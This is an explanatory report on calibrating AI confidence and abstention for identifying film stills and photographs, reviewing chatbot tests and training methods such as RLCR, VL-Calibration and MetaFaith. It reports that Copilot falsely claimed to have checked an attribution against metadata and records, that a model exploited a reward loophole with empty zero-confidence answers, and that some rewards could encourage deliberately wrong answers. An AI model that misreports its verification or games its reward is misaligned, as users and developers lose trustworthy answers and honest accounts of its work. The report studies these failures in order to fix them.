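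Only 14 of the 280 queries produced the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, succeeding slightly more than a quarter of the time. Copilot confidently credited a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith", placed it at a cathedral in Moscow, and claimed to have checked this with image searches, metadata and copyright records.

Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a picture of the recently elected Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, usually Pope Francis. A model shown a still from a recent sequel could make the same kind of mistake, naming a familiar earlier film instead of abstaining.

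Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's explanation for one such error was that it hadn't found the picture in any reputable news outlet, although Reuters had distributed it. In a test made up only of AI-generated stills, that reasoning would have led to correct answers.

The chatbots sometimes hedged when they were right and sounded certain when they were wrong. They declined or expressed uncertainty less often with their extended research modes turned on, which produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Every photograph was traceable, so the test doesn't show whether the chatbots would have declined to identify one that wasn't.

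### Matching, mixing and false abstentions

Answerable and unanswerable stills should differ only in the property being tested. If only the unanswerable stills are dark, a model can succeed by abstaining on every dark picture. Vo and colleagues' probes may have used a similar shortcut to separate damaged pictures from undamaged ones. The natural match for a cropped still is an equally large crop of the same frame that keeps the identifying detail. The natural match for a recent film is an older film of the same genre, budget and fame.

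Testers also need to mix answerable and unanswerable items at random and use a separate conversation for each item. A model that sees twenty unidentifiable stills in a row may keep abstaining because it abstained on the earlier ones. Similarly, testers who try out prompts only on unanswerable items may choose one that makes the model abstain on everything, because that prompt would score best on those items.

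An abstention is false if the model would have given the right answer. "I don't know" is an honest reply if the model doesn't recognise the film, even when the still is answerable. To count false abstentions, testers can ask about the same still again and require a title.

MM-AQA shows how large this drawback can be. In one version, a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with "I Don't Know". The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the exam questions when it reasoned step by step. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

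| Questions and replies | No warning | Warning | Warning and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, abstained | 2% | 48% | 92% |
| Answerable, right | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Answerable, wrong | 32% | 32% | 9% |
| Answerable, abstained | 0% | 7% | 52% |

For every hundred answerable questions, the checker withheld about 23 of the 32 wrong answers, but also about 22 of the 61 right ones. It chose which answers to withhold better than chance, but still withheld nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Results from the unanswerable questions alone would not show this loss, and would make the checker look very successful.

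Whether the checker helps overall depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If one mark is given for each right answer and each abstention on an unanswerable question, and none for anything else, the version with the checker scores 66% when half the questions are unanswerable, against 54% without it. When only one in ten is unanswerable, it scores 44% against 59%. The two versions score the same when about a third are unanswerable. Nobody knows what share of the film stills people post online are unanswerable, so a test should report results for answerable and unanswerable items separately.

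## Training and decoding methods that change reported confidence

Prompts, checkers and corrections applied afterwards leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train a model to report its confidence differently, or change how it turns probabilities into an answer (decoding). None of the five methods below was tested on naming films or rare species from pictures, so the results only suggest what might work for film stills.

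### Making honest confidence pay

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing over abstaining, as right-or-wrong tests do. Any confidence the model states has no effect on its score.

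Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to this score. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its formula is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence as a fraction. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

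p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. The p² term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer. The table shows the average reward for a film still whose most likely title has a 30% chance of being right.

| Reply | Correctness only | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest title, "90%" | 0.30 | −0.27 |
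| Likeliest title, "30%" | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Title certain to be wrong, "0%" | 0 | 0 |

When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it used the loophole described earlier by giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

The choice of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule, but it penalises confident mistakes without limit. Under it, an answer with an honest 30% confidence would get an average reward of about −0.31, less than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. On ordinary questions it didn't do this, but it performed slightly worse than RLCR.

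In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
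|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Half a mark for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's expected calibration error matched its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets), as it would for a model that always reports 100% confidence. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with little or no loss of accuracy. Its confidence scores were much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, so a developer who wanted accurate scores for film stills would probably have to train on them.

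When abstaining scores half a mark, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The model therefore learns little more than whether its chance is above or below 50%. (To get confidence scores from this model, the researchers told it not to abstain during the test.) RLCR doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know", because a title with a 2% chance of being right still scores slightly higher than no title. An ideal RLCR model would name a film even when shown a brick wall, and state 2% confidence. The product's developers would have to turn low confidence scores into abstentions.

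Most of the improvement comes from the reward. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but when the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Even without calibration training, a model's token probabilities gave some indication of whether its answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the other six datasets, RLCR's stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

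### VL-Calibration's separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can misread a picture and then reason correctly from the mistake, and a single confidence number doesn't show whether the doubt is about the reading of the picture or the reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) extends RLCR to vision-language models by training them to report two confidence numbers.

1. *The model states two scores.* It describes the picture, reasons about the question and gives an answer, with one score from 0 to 10 for what it saw and another for its reasoning. Their harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r), is the overall confidence. Scores of 2 for seeing and 9 for reasoning give 33%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%.
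2. *The training program estimates how certain the description is.* There is no answer key for descriptions, so it hides a random 80% of the picture and measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. The program also measures token entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one word at each step. The estimate is the logarithm of the first measure minus the logarithm of the second, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
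3. *The reward combines three parts.* The model earns 1 for a right answer. It loses twice the squared gap between its overall confidence and the outcome, and 0.4 times the squared gap between its score for seeing and the estimate from step 2.
4. *Training adjusts the penalty word by word.* When a reply scores worse than the model's other replies to the same question, training makes all its words less likely. VL-Calibration raises this penalty by up to 10% for the least certain words of the description and lowers it by up to 10% for the most certain.

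Xiao and colleagues trained the models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly mathematics, geometry and logic. The table gives the averages. The middle row for each model shows the best earlier method, usually RLCR retrained on pictures.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | None | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
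| Qwen3-VL 4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 61.0% | 0.55 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.76 | 0.071 |

All three measures improved, but the earlier methods had already produced most of the gain in accuracy and calibration, so VL-Calibration's clearest contribution is to discrimination. On its own, asking for two scores instead of one barely changed the 4B model's ECE, which was 0.164 with two scores and 0.167 with one. The improvement came when the reward also checked the model's confidence in what it saw against the estimate from the altered picture.

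Calibration improved least on questions that need outside knowledge, so the averages are less encouraging for film stills than they look. Of the thirteen benchmarks, A-OKVQA is probably the closest to naming a film, because it asks about everyday scenes and requires general knowledge. Training lowered the 4B model's ECE on it only from 0.022 to 0.017, and the 8B model's rose from 0.057 to 0.059. The paper reports a larger drop, from 0.112 to 0.017, but that comparison is with an earlier training method. AUROC did improve, from 0.58 to 0.70 for the 4B model and from 0.64 to 0.69 for the 8B model. On MMMU-Pro's university-level questions, the trained 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335.

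A third score, for recognition, would suit naming films better, because neither existing score is well suited to reporting that a film is unfamiliar. The score for seeing can rightly be high for a film the model never learned, so the doubt would have to lower the score for reasoning, even if the reasoning contains no mistake.

The estimate from the altered picture also measures how much a description depends on the picture, rather than whether it is accurate. A model that firmly mistakes the creatures for dancers would describe dancers with low entropy, and its words would change when most of the picture was hidden, so it would earn a reward for being confident in a wrong description. Xiao and colleagues checked the estimate against Gemini 3 Pro's judgements of 1,500 picture descriptions. It separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, which makes it useful for training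 but often wrong.

The weights in the reward could encourage deliberately wrong answers on hard pictures. Because the confidence penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns 2p² − p on average, ignoring the small term for seeing. This is negative when p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. RLCR's equal weights avoid this problem. The models apparently didn't learn to answer wrongly on purpose, since accuracy rose even on MathVision, where the untrained 4B model got only 17% right. But a set of obscure films would contain many stills that the model can rarely name, even after training, so a developer would be wise to restore the equal weights before training on one.

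### VL-Calibration without the picture, and its confident errors

Xiao and colleagues also removed the pictures from the mathematics benchmark DynaMath and left the questions unchanged. The table shows the 4B models' average confidence.

| Training | Picture present | Picture missing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 70% | 23 points |
| RLCR | 94% | 53% | 41 points |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% | 62 points |

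VL-Calibration had by far the largest fall in reported confidence. The paper doesn't report how many of the questions the model could still answer or guess without a picture, so it's unclear whether 22% is low enough. A missing picture is also easier to notice than a sharp frame with no distinguishing feature.

The researchers reviewed 1,000 examples by hand to study the remaining errors. Among wrong answers with an overall confidence above 40%, the most common cause was visual hallucination, where the model reported something that wasn't in the picture. Other errors came from faulty reasoning or from relying on what is usually true instead of what the picture showed. Right answers with confidence below 50% mostly involved details that were hard to see.

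A threshold of 40% is low for calling an error "confident", and the two confidence ranges overlap, since 45% counts as high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right. The analysis therefore provides little evidence of how often the trained model is wrong when it reports 90% confidence, which matters most to someone deciding whether to look up a film. It does suggest that misperception is the main weakness remaining after training. This fits the method, which can't distinguish a firm misreading from a correct reading.

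### Teaching confidence with noise on one object

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used damaged pictures as training examples. For a question about a plate of food, a small language model picks out the key object, such as a steak. Two image tools then find the steak and trace its outline, and the program adds noise to the steak while leaving the rest of the picture clear.

The amount of noise determines the confidence the model is trained to state. The number of noise steps rises evenly as the target confidence falls from 100% (no noise) to 0% (maximum noise). The researchers first train the model to give the target number, then to prefer that number to its opposite, such as 70% to 30%. The second stage has no effect at 50%, where the two numbers are identical. They ask the model how certain it is about "the model's answer", as if another model had given the answer, because asking about its own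 answer often produced inflated numbers.

These targets are based on the noise setting, not on how often the model is right. If a model can still recognise the steak 95% of the time at the noise level labelled 70%, training will make it underconfident. The more serious problem for film stills is that an undamaged picture always gets a target of 100%, so a sharp frame from a film the model never learned would teach it to be certain of a wrong title.

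Zhao and colleagues tested the method on questions about whether an object is present in a picture and about objects' attributes and relations. They report that stated confidence matched correctness better and that accuracy held steady or improved. The large fall in Qwen-VL's Brier score described earlier came from this method, but that fall doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination improved. The method best suits blurred or partly hidden subjects. A developer could combine it with RLCR's reward so that the model also learns from its mistakes on clear pictures.

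### Training wording to match the model's consistency

MetaFaith used prompts to make a model's hedges match its internal uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models for the same goal. "Metacognitive" here refers to a model's ability to judge its own performance.

In the first stage, the model attaches a confidence number to each sentence. The training program estimates the model's internal confidence from how well repeated samples agree, and rewards numbers close to that estimate. It gives smaller rewards for correct answers, for confidence that matches correctness, and for keeping to the format.

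The model also predicts what share of its numbers will be faithful. If it predicts 95% and three of four sentences pass, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, and its self-assessment score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. When a reply's numbers are more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its reward advantage by one plus this score, here 1.96. The model therefore learns most from faithful replies whose faithfulness it predicted accurately.

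In the second stage, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply with hedges that fit the numbers. The trained model therefore doesn't learn to choose the hedges itself, and a chatbot using this method would need the rewriting step for every reply.

The table shows average faithfulness over ten sets of text questions, where 1 is perfect. The two training columns score the model's numbers, and the last column scores the rewritten wording.

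| Model | Untrained | MetaFaith prompt | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Metacognitive feedback | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The gain is large and carried over to mathematics and science questions, although the training used only 2,000 factual questions. With MetaFaith prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3, but ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well.

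Liu and colleagues trained language models that take only text, so they did not test the method on images. The method improved faithfulness, which is separate from both calibration and discrimination. A model can score well on faithfulness by sounding certain about a wrong title, as in the *Aftersun* reply. The smaller reward for matching confidence to correctness discourages this, but it can have little effect if the model's samples all agree on the wrong film. For film stills, the method would be most useful where repeated answers vary, as with Grok's guesses about the hospital image.

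### Withholding an answer without asking the model

A system could also ignore the model's stated confidence and check how much the picture supports the answer. Gu, Santana and Cruz (2026) describe a way to do this in *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering*, but they haven't run it on any model and call its effectiveness an untested hypothesis. The results in their paper come from earlier methods.

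The proposed system first compares how probable each candidate word is given the whole picture, several crops of it and an empty image. A word gains support if the picture makes it more likely, and loses some if the crops give inconsistent results. Next, the system shifts the model's probabilities towards the supported words, within a fixed limit and only among words the model already found plausible. Finally, it calculates a risk score for the answer, releases the answer if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

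Like the black-picture test suggested earlier, this check might have caught *Aftersun* if Grok took the title from the username. It would help less when the picture itself suggests the wrong title, such as *Mockingjay – Part 1* for a frame from *Part 2*. It could also reject a correct title that rests on one small detail, because most crops would miss it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with small objects.

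The threshold comes from pictures with known answers. To allow for luck, the system adds a margin to the error rate it observes among released answers:

margin = √(ln(L/δ) / 2n)

Here L is the number of thresholds the system tries, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of answers released. With 20 thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, 1,000 released answers give a margin of 5.5 percentage points, so guaranteeing at most 10% errors would require an observed error rate of 4.5% or less. With fewer than 300 released answers, the system couldn't guarantee this even if every answer were right. The guarantee also applies only to pictures like those used to set the threshold.

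If the method works, it will mainly improve the accuracy of the answers it releases, but it will release fewer of them. The planned tests cover the presence, number, position and colour of objects.

### Whether the trained number depends on the picture

A model's stated confidence can become better calibrated without depending on what the model saw. In a text example from Damani and colleagues, a model trained only for correctness stated 85–100% confidence on everything, which made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it got about 90% right. VL-Calibration's stated confidence on images may have a similar problem, since it hardly responds to the model's written reasoning, as noted earlier.

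The test with missing pictures is the best answer to this objection, because VL-Calibration's confidence fell by 62 points even though the questions stayed the same. Even RLCR, whose reward includes nothing about the picture, widened the gap in confidence between present and missing pictures from 23 points to 41. Rewarding accurate confidence apparently encourages a model to use the picture when it sets its confidence, since the picture helps predict whether the answer will be right. But the test shows only that confidence depends on whether there is a picture, and it may depend much less on what the picture shows.

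Film naming would allow a stricter test than a mathematics benchmark, where a model can learn which kinds of question are hard and lower its confidence on those. In film naming, the question is always "Which film is this?", so if confidence separates right titles from wrong ones, the information must come from the picture, the surrounding text or the title the model gives. Testers can remove the surrounding text, but the title is harder to rule out, because a model could state 80% for famous films and 30% for obscure ones. To check for this, testers could collect all the frames that a model labels *Mockingjay – Part 2* and see whether its confidence is higher for the ones that come from that film.
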